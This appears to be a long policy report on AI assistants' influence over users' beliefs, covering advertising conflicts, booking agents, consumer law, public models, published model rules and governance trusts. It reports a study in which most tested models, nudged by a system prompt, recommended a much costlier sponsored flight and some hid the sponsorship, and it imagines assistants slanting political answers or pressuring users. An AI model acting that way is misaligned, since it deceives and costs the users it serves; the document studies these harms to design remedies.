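The conflict of interest also remains, even if OpenAI handles it well. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, describes the advertiser as a second customer, the one with "the real money". OpenAI can show more ads to people who spend longer in ChatGPT, so it has a financial reason to prolong conversations that a loyal adviser would end.

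Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how chatbots could behave if a company let sponsors influence their answers. They simulated a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt suggested prioritising airlines that paid a commission. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between an unsponsored flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Of the 23 models tested, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64 per cent) than to those who seemed poor (49 per cent). Some models also failed to disclose that a flight was sponsored.

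This shows that a mild suggestion in a system prompt is often enough to make a model disloyal, although it was not a test of ChatGPT's real ads, which OpenAI keeps outside the answer. Users can defend themselves easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) to a question removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models it tested, except where the sponsored product was harmful. But this defense requires users to suspect a problem first, which a duty of loyalty would not.

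People with less money may also see more ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses an audit in which researchers created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The odds of an ad fell by about 2 per cent with each additional $1,000 of median household income associated with an account, so they would be about 64 per cent lower for an account with $50,000 more (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The audit can't show whether OpenAI or its advertisers caused this. Either way, people who can afford a more expensive plan can avoid the conflict of interest, while others mostly have to trust OpenAI to manage it.

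*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* raises the possibility that a political party could pay to influence a chatbot's answers about politics. Nothing suggests that OpenAI sells such influence, and its current rules keep ads away from politics. But OpenAI sets those rules itself, and Altman's change of mind about advertising shows how quickly they can change. A statutory duty would stop OpenAI from changing the rule on political ads on its own.

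### Agents that buy and book

A personal agent is an assistant that can act for its user, for example by buying things, sending emails and making reservations. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun lists six recent ones, including Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots and Google's Gemini Spark. He expects agents to be much harder to leave than chatbots, because they know their users' preferences and work through their bank, calendar and email. He also warns that users can't tell whether an agent is serving them or the company that owns it.

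Suppose the woman in Leeds asks an agent to book the cheapest decent hotel in York. One hotel costs £80 and pays the provider a 5 per cent commission, or £4. An equally good one costs £100 and pays 15 per cent, or £15. If the agent books the second, the provider earns £11 more and she pays £20 more. Under Lange's approach, the provider should first try to eliminate the conflict, perhaps by charging her a flat fee and refusing commissions. Otherwise, it could hide the commission rates from the model that picks the hotel and have an auditor check that bookings aren't skewed towards hotels that pay higher rates. If they were, the provider would have to stop taking commissions or stop booking hotels.

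A duty of loyalty is easier to apply to this booking than to a conversation about politics, because the user has stated a clear aim and the booking leaves a record of the price, the commission and the alternatives. The law is also closer to covering it. Someone who acts for another person with their authority is legally an agent, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that such agents must act loyally for the other person's benefit in everything connected with the job. Software can't owe a legal duty, so a court would have to decide that the provider was the agent.

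Von Thun makes four proposals:

1. Use competition policy to stop large technology companies from favouring their own agents.
2. Require interoperability, so that people can switch easily.
3. Ban invasive surveillance.
4. Require agents to act in the interests of their users and not their owners.

He directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, where Khan was a fellow when she criticised Balkin's idea. His list largely answers her objection because it combines loyalty with measures against dominance. The proposals conflict in places. An agent needs access to someone's messages to be useful, so lawmakers would have to say which access counts as invasive. An easy switch to a rival also means giving that company the same access.

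Agents may affect beliefs as well as purchases. Von Thun fears that agents that tailor information to people's prejudices could increase polarisation and take readers and income from news outlets. A duty to serve the user wouldn't clearly prevent either harm, since the user may have asked for tailored news.

### Freedom of thought and cognitive liberty

Users might also have a claim under human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights both protect freedom of thought. Radsch describes this as a right to form opinions without interference, to keep one's thoughts private without penalty, and to be protected from cognitive manipulation. "Cognitive liberty", a newer and looser term for people's control over their own minds, does not appear in either treaty.

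Radsch wants laws that prohibit cognitive manipulation and require AI agents to act in their users' best interests. She says that companies face no clear restrictions on interfering with people's mental autonomy. This is slightly overstated, because consumer law and the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation both restrict such interference, although neither was written to protect thought itself.

As with media pluralism, a claimant would have to bring her case against her government, for failing to protect her from the provider. She would need evidence that the provider had interfered with her thinking, but no outside researcher has yet been able to measure how a real assistant's slant affects users' thinking. She would also have to persuade the court that this was manipulation and not ordinary persuasion. Governments may limit many rights for good reasons, but not the freedom to hold a thought.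 Judges therefore have reason to define interference narrowly, because under a broad definition an election leaflet would violate the right.

Radsch also wants to prohibit experiments on people's thinking without their consent. That is reasonable, but a randomised test of a provider's influence could then include only volunteers, who may not resemble its other users.

### Consumer law and deceptive design

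Consumer law is more practical, because it already applies and asks for less proof. Under the American Federal Trade Commission's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A statement, an omission or a practice is likely to mislead people.
2. Those people are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do about a product.

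The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Individuals can't sue under the federal statute, but many states let them sue under similar state laws, often only if they have lost money. Wu and colleagues point out that the commission has already objected to rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payments, which is close to what their simulated assistants produced.

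Mondaq's *Advertising In ChatGPT* explains that British law also prohibits businesses from concealing the commercial intent of a communication, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Compliance will depend mainly on whether an average consumer recognizes an ad as an ad. OpenAI's "Sponsored" label may not be enough, because British advertising guidance warns that the word is too ambiguous. Retailers who advertise in ChatGPT share the responsibility, even though OpenAI designs the page.

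Deceptive design, often called "dark patterns", is interface design that pushes people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box that offers only "accept" and "remind me later". An assistant could do the same in conversation by repeatedly asking a user to turn on its memory after she has declined. This would be harder to prove, because every visitor to a website sees the same box, while each conversation is different. A claimant would need her own chat history as evidence, and a regulator would need the histories of many users.

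The hotel booking would probably make a good consumer case, since the user paid £20 more because of a commission she didn't know about. A secret political slant would make a weak case because deciding how to vote is not a purchase. The claimant would have to connect the slant to a purchase, for instance by showing that she subscribed because the provider advertised its assistant as impartial. If the provider had said nothing about impartiality, she would have to argue that its silence misled her and that she would have chosen another product had she known about the slant.

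### When every user welcomes the answer

All of these claims protect one person in her dealings with one company, but some influence harms nobody in that relationship. For example, an assistant could lean towards each user's own party, as the Princeton audits found that ChatGPT did very slightly when its memory was on. Its facts could be correct, its answers unsponsored, and its provider open about adapting them to users' views, and users could like it. There would be no conflict of interest to support a fiduciary claim and no lost money to support a consumer claim, and a user who agrees with her assistant is unlikely to complain that it interfered with her thoughts.

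The effect on the public could still be serious. Suppose voters are split evenly between two parties, and on a 100-point scale of opinion about taxes, one party's voters average 35 and the other's average 65. If the assistant moves each side 2 points further from the center, the average stays at 50, but the gap between the parties grows from 30 points to 34, and a compromise becomes harder to reach.

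The assistant could also change who wins an election. If its encouragement led an additional 1 per cent of one party's supporters to vote, but only 0.4 per cent of the other's, the first party would gain 50,000 votes and the second 20,000. Nobody has shown that a slanted assistant does this, but in the petition experiments, persuasion produced signatures mainly from people who already agreed. The 30,000-vote advantage would also affect people who have never used the assistant and so have no relationship with the provider on which to base a claim.

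Lawyers for those people might try to stretch the duty of loyalty. Erickson says a trusted adviser should sometimes gently challenge a user, and under Lange's account a provider would be disloyal if it kept the partisan lean to retain subscribers. These arguments would cover some cases, but a user may sincerely want answers that reflect her outlook, and the provider may gain nothing by supplying them. To refuse her, the provider would have to decide that hearing the other side was better for her, which would give it more influence over her political views. Lange confines his account to individual users and leaves conflicts between them for later work.

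The professions deal with a similar problem by adding a second duty. A lawyer owes loyalty to her client, but she also owes a duty to the court, so she may not mislead a judge even when the client would benefit. An equivalent for AI would be a separate duty to the public, which someone other than the satisfied user could enforce. Lange's duty of care might supply some of the evidence needed for enforcement, because it would require providers to monitor their users as a group for gradual harms that no individual can see. The same monitoring could reveal that the views of two parties' supporters were diverging. But as Lange acknowledges, watching users more closely would also give providers more power over them.

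## Building public alternatives and outside control of company rules

Audits, neutrality rules and duties of loyalty leave the provider in charge of its assistant and make somebody else check what it does. Governments can also supply AI systems themselves, so that people depend less on a few companies, or give outsiders a say in the rules that companies set for their models. Neither approach requires governments to judge an assistant's answers. So far, the public models have few users, and the companies have mostly written the terms on which outsiders take part.

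### Public models

The best-known public model is Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025 by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. Its weights are open, and the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site also offers the code, the principles behind its post-training, and the training data, which most open-weight models come without.

Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the model was downloaded four million times in its first year and that the project's community lead had heard of at least 70 deployments. The number of deployments is more useful, because a download may lead to thousands of conversations or to none. The canton of Ticino, for example, is moving its automated translation of official documents to Apertus, mainly to help its migration office, which handles sensitive documents in several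 languages.

Apertus's developers say they never meant it to be a public ChatGPT. PCtipp's *Schweizer KI-Sprachmodell Apertus ist verfügbar* explains that anyone who wants to use the model in practice also needs servers or a cloud service, and perhaps an interface. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that works with Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. Liip, a Zurich agency, tried the model in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. It found version 1.5 much better than the first, but still worse than commercial models at keeping to its sources, and it hasn't yet used Apertus for a client. Some of the gap comes from the model's openness, because the developers avoid data that they couldn't publish.

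The European Union is funding two models. In December 2026 a consortium released the first, which OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes as a research foundation. It can continue a text but can't hold a conversation, though a conversational version should follow within weeks. Its training data covers 35 languages, but 80 per cent of it is English, mathematics and code. Public funding therefore doesn't automatically remove the dominance of English that worries Abiri and Towfigh. Apertus does better, with about 40 per cent of its data in languages other than English.

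The second EU model would be much larger than Apertus, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters. According to Pala's *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (2026), the European Commission chose a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026) reports that the prize is up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for one year.

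### Public computing power

Most of the public money goes into data centres. The EU wants up to seven "AI gigafactories", and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that they could receive up to €10 billion in public funding and at least €20 billion from private investors. But Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) finds that only about €1 billion of EU money is secure, with member states expected to match it. Even the full €30 billion would be small beside the more than $600 billion that large American technology companies planned to spend on data centres in 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*.

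Construction of the EU's AI gigafactories hasn't started. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium-sized sites from November to February 2027 (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)), and the deadline for the largest sites is now 30 December (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called an earlier delay very regrettable and hoped that projects could begin within a year (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)). There may also be too few customers. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports industry doubts that many European companies want to rent chips to train their own models.

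The gigafactories would do little to change who controls AI answers unless somebody used them to build an assistant that people liked. Private consortia would run the sites, and governments would mainly promise to buy computing time. The chips would probably still come from American companies, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

The United States supplies computing power to researchers through the National AI Research Resource, which has supported more than 800 projects since January 2024 but still has no permanent legal status (MeriTalk, *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*). FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* describes the latest attempt to give it that status. The resource's new operations centre will get $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026), and the NSF, the federal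 science agency that funds it, has announced another $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs. This could help academics run larger audits of the AI assistants people already use, but it doesn't provide a public assistant.

### California's universities do both

Some of the most practical public assistants are on American campuses. CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) describes TritonGPT, which the University of California, San Diego built and has helped other campuses adapt. California's community colleges want $21 million from the state to build something similar on open-weight models. An adviser to the colleges expects it to cost a fraction of what commercial products do and to protect privacy better, but says users will have to write prompts more carefully.

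The same universities keep buying from OpenAI. In November 2026 the University of California agreed to pay $1.2 million a year to offer ChatGPT on all ten campuses, although faculty leaders had asked it to wait (Los Angeles Times' *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution* (2026)). If the deal covers 400,000 people, that is $3 per person per year, compared with at least $10 per user per month under the previous contract. The two prices aren't fully comparable because the new fee covers only basic models. Still, a public assistant will struggle to compete on price with a company that can afford to charge so little for access to students.

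### Whether an unpopular alternative helps

A public assistant that few people use has almost no direct effect on a provider's influence. For example, if a slanted assistant changes 40,000 votes when 80 per cent of ten million voters use it, it would still change 39,000 after 2 per cent of all voters switched from it to a public one.

Public options can also work indirectly. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that they increase competition and guarantee open access to a basic resource. Even a small public service can restrain what private companies charge if it is cheap, because customers notice prices. It can't restrain a hidden slant in the same way, because customers don't notice the slant.

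A small public model is more valuable as a component of other services and as a reference for researchers. Ticino uses Apertus to produce translations, and no American provider can change that model, though people who read the translations may never have heard of it. If a new version of Apertus changed its political positions, as Grok 4.3 did, outside researchers could look for the reason in its training data and code. Apertus would be a poor standard of neutrality, though, because Swissinfo has found that it is biased too.

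Public models also protect against suddenly losing access to AI. Clubic reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were temporarily unavailable to foreign nationals in 2026. A hospital or ministry that could switch to a public model, even a weaker one, would have less reason to accept whatever terms a foreign provider or its government set.

A public model needs user feedback to become more popular, but it lacks that feedback because few people use it. Apertus has a partial solution. Proton, the Swiss company behind the assistant Lumo, will pass on feedback that its users volunteer (Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026)).

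A public search index might do more to counter concentrated influence over belief than another public model would. Liip's tool gave the wrong population for Zurich partly because the search software missed the latest source. A public index could also free public assistants from depending on Google's ranking. The EU-funded research project OpenWebSearch.eu has built a pilot open index, but it is tiny compared with the gigafactory plan.

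### What open weights can fix

Private companies also release models with open weights. Auditors can keep a copy of such a model and test it years later, which nobody can do with Grok 3, and people who dislike a model's slant can retrain it. In 2025 a US government testing centre found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The centre works for a rival government, but others had also noticed the problem. Perplexity had already released a version of a DeepSeek model retrained to discuss subjects censored in China.

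Retraining a model transfers its influence to whoever retrains it. Perplexity, a university or a political party could each make a version of the same model, and a party might not mention its changes. Open release also adds safety risks. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal for regulating AI companies, Ball (2025) points out that people with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with little computing power, and that its developer usually can't monitor how they use it. He still thinks the benefits of open models probably outweigh the added risks for now.

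A law forcing every provider to release its model weights would be a drastic response to slant. Audits would only require providers to deposit each retired model, with its system prompts, in a secure archive where approved researchers could run it. This would preserve the evidence for audits but wouldn't give users an alternative.

### Keeping ministers out of a public assistant

A government that pays for an AI assistant may be tempted to control what the assistant tells people about the government. Public broadcasters have faced this problem for a century, and their safeguards mainly cover appointments, funding and editorial independence.

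In 2014 Germany's Constitutional Court held that politicians and others close to the state may fill no more than a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national broadcaster. In Britain, the government chooses the BBC's chair, but a Royal Charter, normally renewed about once a decade, guarantees the BBC's editorial independence. Ofcom handles complaints that the BBC's own process hasn't resolved. The European Media Freedom Act requires open appointment procedures and adequate, predictable funding for public broadcasters throughout the EU.

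Funding is often the weak point. American public broadcasting used to receive its federal money two years in advance, so that politicians couldn't punish it for its current programmes. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved, and the corporation that distributed the money voted to dissolve itself six months later.

Ministers should not be able to make editorial decisions about a public assistant, including the wording of its system prompt, its post-training guidelines and its choice of search sources. An assistant is easier to capture than a broadcaster, because one compliant engineer can change a prompt, while a minister who wants slanted news has to get it past hundreds of journalists, some of whom will leak or resign. The assistant's operator should therefore publish every prompt change immediately and require more than one person to approve it. Apertus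 already has some protection because universities run it and publish how they trained it, but those publications don't show what instructions a ministry adds when it builds a chatbot on the model.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *How should AI knowledge be governed?* that whether an AI system is public depends on whether a community can examine and correct what the system treats as knowledge, not on who owns it. They would give AI tutors an explicit map of a subject, showing for instance which ideas a student must learn first. Each link in the map would record who proposed it, on what evidence and when somebody last checked it. A shared "trunk" would hold what experts agree on, and "branches" would hold legitimate alternatives.

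For disability benefits, the trunk might contain the eligibility rules, and the branches might contain the arguments over whether those rules are fair. The woman in Leeds could then see which parts of an answer people dispute. But the system is designed for schools, where teachers broadly agree on much of the material, whereas in politics people would disagree most about what belongs in the trunk.

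### Published rules for models

The second approach starts from rules that companies have already written. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution and published a long new version in January 2026. This version tells Claude to be even-handed on political subjects by default. It also warns that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

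The companies publish these documents and also train their models on them. In Anthropic's original method, from 2022, a model wrote an answer, criticised it against a written principle and revised it, and the company trained the model on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices guided a further round of training. Changing the wording can therefore change what the model tells people, though not always in the way the writers expect, as Grok's prompts showed.

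Anyone can read a company's published rules for its model and test the model against them. A consumer agency might act if the company secretly ignored those rules, but the company can lawfully rewrite them whenever it likes, and nobody outside it can veto the change. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainstream models but not some specialised ones, so users need to know which model they are using to tell whether it applies.

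### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether the public could write these rules. Their experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, went as follows:

1. About 1,000 American adults voted on statements about how an AI should behave and added their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that lacked broad agreement, and turned the rest into a constitution.
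3. Anthropic trained one model on this public constitution and another on a version that its own staff had written.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more weight on objectivity and access for people with disabilities. The two models performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions that the researchers measured. The models had similar political leanings.

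The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on rules the public wrote. Participants split into two groups with different opinions, and the organisers left out statements that divided the groups. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it avoids the hardest disputes, and a model's slant matters most where people disagree. Anthropic also chose the participants, set the threshold for agreement and edited the result.

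The practical effect was small. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries about its Model Spec and changed some of the passages they disagreed with, but OpenAI decided which ones. Neither group of participants could appoint anyone, inspect the trained product, block a later change or sue if the company ignored them.

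### Giving outsiders a veto

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose making participation binding in *The Last Vote*. They name seven groups with a claim to take part, including elected representatives, civil society, industry and the communities that AI affects. Low-risk uses would need only consultation, and medium-risk uses would go to citizen panels. For high-risk uses, the groups would share formal authority, with vetoes and a right of appeal. Within four years, chatbots aimed at voters would need to be assessed by a committee that could order changes or shut them down.

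Vetoes make bad changes harder but also delay good ones. If seven groups each independently approved nine proposals in ten, all seven would approve a given proposal only 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), so a correction to a slanted model could easily fail. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that it is unclear who may speak for an affected community, and that their plan has few ways to force a powerful company to comply.

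Meta's Oversight Board shows how much control a company may give up voluntarily. Meta set up the board in 2020 and pays for it through a trust. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its advice on general policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised the company for acting hastily. A similar body for an AI company could settle complaints about individual answers while the company kept control of the system prompt that shaped them.

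### Private regulators with a government licence

Ball proposes a system between state regulation and self-regulation, in which the government would license several private bodies to set safety standards and check that AI companies meet them. Companies could choose whether to join a body and which one. Those that met their body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models. The competing bodies could try different methods, and the government would oversee them all.

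Ball would regulate the whole company rather than individual models, because models change almost weekly. This part of the proposal suits influence over belief well, since a private regulator could then examine prompts, search contracts and staff procedures, which a test of one model would miss.

Protection from lawsuits would give a provider almost no reason to accept checks for slant, because slant that the provider causes isn't misuse by a customer and creates little legal risk. Ball's proposal mainly addresses physical harm and loss of property, but he suggests that lawmakers could add a problem such as algorithmic bias if they also protected companies from the corresponding civil rights claims. By the same logic, a company that submitted to checks for slant would get protection from consumer law. The public would then lose its most practical existing claim, which is against a provider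 that falsely advertises its assistant as neutral.

Companies would also choose their regulator, as they choose their auditors under the Digital Services Act. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a company could still leave the scheme if it gave up its legal protection.

### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Outsiders can also influence a company's rules by choosing its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company and experience in fields such as AI safety and public policy. One of them, appointed in January 2026, is a former judge of the California Supreme Court (Anthropic (2026)). OpenAI began as a non-profit, and since a reorganisation in October 2025 a charity called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business. The two arrangements differ in important ways:

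| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | The sitting trustees | The sitting directors |
| Power over the company's board | Elects and removes a majority | Appoints and removes all directors |
| Power to block a model | None directly | Its safety committee can halt a release |
| Who can enforce its purpose in court | The company and some long-term shareholders | State attorneys general |
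| Changing the arrangement | A large enough majority of shareholders can override the trustees | The company must give the attorneys general of California and Delaware notice |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that, under Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. Presumably, the directors it elects could still do so.

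The shareholder majority needed to override Anthropic's trustees rises over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). If the founders' votes count towards that majority, other shareholders could not reach it without them. That would protect the trust from investors but leave it more dependent on the founders.

Ordinary users have no rights under either arrangement. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue if directors fail to do so, and in a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives Anthropic's expected value as $1.5 trillion, which would make 2 per cent worth $30 billion. The $2 million threshold would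 therefore apply, but ordinary users could not afford that either. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest cooperatives for some AI businesses, which would at least give users votes as owners.

Formal power over a board may also fail in a crisis. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable shares pressed for his return. He was back five days later, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned (Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*). Anthropic's top lawyer told worried investors that this couldn't happen there, but Anthropic also depends on investors, cloud suppliers and staff who could leave.

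Neither body is designed to detect or correct slant in a model's answers. Trustees would also act too slowly to prevent it, since changing a company's direction by replacing directors takes months and an employee can change a system prompt in minutes. Trustees could still help by instructing the board to log prompt changes, commission outside tests of political answers and publish the results.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

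A company can easily change its own rules, as Anthropic did with its safety policy. In 2023 it promised to pause training more powerful models, or withhold them, if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause on its own, arguing that this would do little good if less careful competitors continued.

That argument may be right, and a promise that made sense for one company in 2023 may not make sense three years later. But people who relied on the promise could not enforce it. The policy let Anthropic's board amend it after consulting the trust, and no regulator or member of the public had to agree. The promise concerned catastrophic risks, a subject the company considers central to its purpose. A commitment to political even-handedness would have no stronger legal protection, and a company under commercial or government pressure could weaken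 it in the same way.

Anthropic announced its change, so people could at least debate it. A legislature could ensure the same for every large provider by requiring providers to publish the rules their assistants follow and give a month's notice before changing them, with an exception for urgent repairs such as the one Grok needed in July 2025. Providers would still decide what the rules were.

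## Comparing the tools on one worked case

In this invented case, an EU country with ten million adults is eight weeks from a national election, and 40 per cent of them use the same assistant. The provider quietly changes the settings for how the assistant weights sources when it searches the web. The assistant now relies less on the public broadcaster and more on a newspaper hostile to Party A. Its answers about Party A's policies become less favourable as a result, although every statement in them is true.

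The effect may well be tiny. On the earlier estimate for covert persuasion, average opinion would move by about 0.05 of a point on a 100-point scale. But nobody could confirm that figure during the campaign, and if the parties are almost level, even a small effect could matter. An authority that wants to respond has five questions to ask of each tool:

1. Would anyone notice the change?
2. Does the law reach it?
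3. Can the tool work before the vote?
4. Can it undo the change?
5. Could a government abuse it?

### How long past cases took

Eight weeks is 56 days. A provider could change its assistant and change it back several times in that period, but most legal proceedings would barely have started:

- The US government sued Google over search in October 2020. The court entered final judgment on 5 December 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), so the case took just over five years.
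- The European Commission opened its Digital Services Act (DSA) case against X on 18 December 2023 and fined the company on 5 December 2025. The dates come from Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, and they are 718 days apart.
- The DSA case against AliExpress, an online marketplace, took 858 days, from 14 March 2024 to 20 July 2026, on the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission fined AliExpress EUR 550 million for noncompliance with obligations*.
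- xAI withdrew one of Grok's July 2025 instructions about two days after adding it and another after four days, as The Decoder's timeline shows.

Even a final decision doesn't fix anything immediately. In the Google case, the judge was worried in late October 2026 about how long the remedies were taking to prepare (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The appeals will be argued in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). After a DSA fine, the company proposes a plan, and the Commission then decides whether it is good enough. Under the timetable in Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record 550 million* (2026), about five months pass before AliExpress's period for making repairs begins. X's plan took 223 days to be accepted, going by the date in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Summer of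 Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*.

Settling is not much faster. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content. It accepted Meta's promises 13 months later and gave the company another four months to carry them out, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The Commission defends its pace by saying that its decisions have to survive in court, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. That is a good reason for taking care over a fine, but an authority with 56 days can't wait that long.

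The closest precedent for the invented case is the Commission's investigation of TikTok's conduct during Romania's presidential election. The first round took place on 24 November 2024, and the Commission opened proceedings 23 days later. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reported that the investigation was still running almost two years after that. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round, but few people would want an election annulled over a change in an assistant's sources.

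### Interim measures and urgent court orders

Authorities can sometimes order a company to act before they finish investigating it. The Commission used such interim measures under competition law in June 2026, when it made Meta reopen WhatsApp to rival assistants. This was six months after it opened the case and about eight months after Meta changed its policy. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) notes that the two previous uses were in 2019 and 2001, and that a court suspended the 2001 order.

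Article 70 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, gives the Commission a similar power for urgent cases. The Commission doesn't appear to have used it yet. When it opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026, it said only that it might impose interim measures if X made no meaningful changes.

National courts have come closer to acting in time. In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to a personalised feed after they had chosen another one. On 2 October, 27 days before the Dutch election, an Amsterdam court gave Meta two weeks to fix this. Meta told the court that the work would take six to twelve months. An appeal court then extended the deadline to 31 December (Bits of Freedom, 2025). *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that Meta made the changes on 6 January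 2026. That was 96 days after the ruling, far sooner than Meta had estimated, but 69 days after the vote.

Researchers have had mixed results in court, where a fast order is of little use if the company can delay obeying it until after the vote. Democracy Reporting International went to court over X's data on the Hungarian election on 17 December 2025 and won on appeal 62 days later, about two months before the vote. The Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) held that the group didn't have to apply early enough for an ordinary lawsuit to finish before the vote. A year earlier, the group had obtained an order within two days of filing, but X appealed, the German election passed, and the court lifted the order before the group had received any data, as heise online's *Data access for researchers* reports.

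### Results for each tool

The table assumes that the assistant is subject to the DSA's strictest rules, as ChatGPT will be from January 2027. It also assumes that a legislature has adopted each tool that is still a proposal.

| Tool | Would anyone notice? | Does the law reach the change? | Can it act before the vote? | Can it undo the change? | Could a government abuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
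| Copyright and contract | No | Only if the provider broke a licence or promise | Unlikely | Rarely; claims mostly lead to payment | Little scope |
| Competition and market-access law | No | Only if the change harms rivals or breaks a ranking rule | Very unlikely | It can restore access but not balance | Some, through ranking rules |
| Yearly risk assessment and audit | Perhaps, months later | Yes, as a risk to elections | No | Yes, after the vote | Some |
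| DSA interim measures | Only with outside evidence | Probably | Possibly, but apparently untried | Yes, for a limited period | Considerable scope |
| Weekly outside tests | Yes, if they began before the change | No; they supply evidence | Yes | Only if the provider agrees | Some, through the timing of findings |
| Change log with advance notice | Yes, if the provider is honest | Yes, if the log must cover sources | Yes | Not by itself | Little scope |
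| Duty of neutrality or source diversity | Only with outside evidence | Yes in Europe; probably unenforceable in the US | Only through an urgent court order | Yes | A great deal |
| Duty of loyalty and consumer law | Only with outside evidence | If the provider hid a conflict or falsely promised neutrality | Possibly, through an urgent order | Yes | Some |
| Public assistant | Perhaps, by comparison | No | Only if many people already use it | No | A great deal, without safeguards |
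| Trustees or outside panels | Only if staff tell them | Only if company rules cover it | Unlikely | Yes, if they can instruct the company | Little scope |

Weekly tests do well on timing, but only if they began before the change. Suppose the assistant used to cite the broadcaster in 30 per cent of its answers about Party A and now does so in 10 per cent. A hundred runs before the change and a hundred after would clearly show the drop. Detecting a fall from 30 to 25 per cent would take about 1,300 runs before and 1,300 after. A tester who began the week after the change would see only a low figure and could not tell that it had fallen.

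Publishing the result could make the slant less persuasive even before the provider fixes it, since an accusation of bias reduced persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. But a false accusation might do the same, so an official who controlled the tests could damage an assistant's credibility in the last week of a campaign. A body that ministers can't instruct should therefore run the tests.

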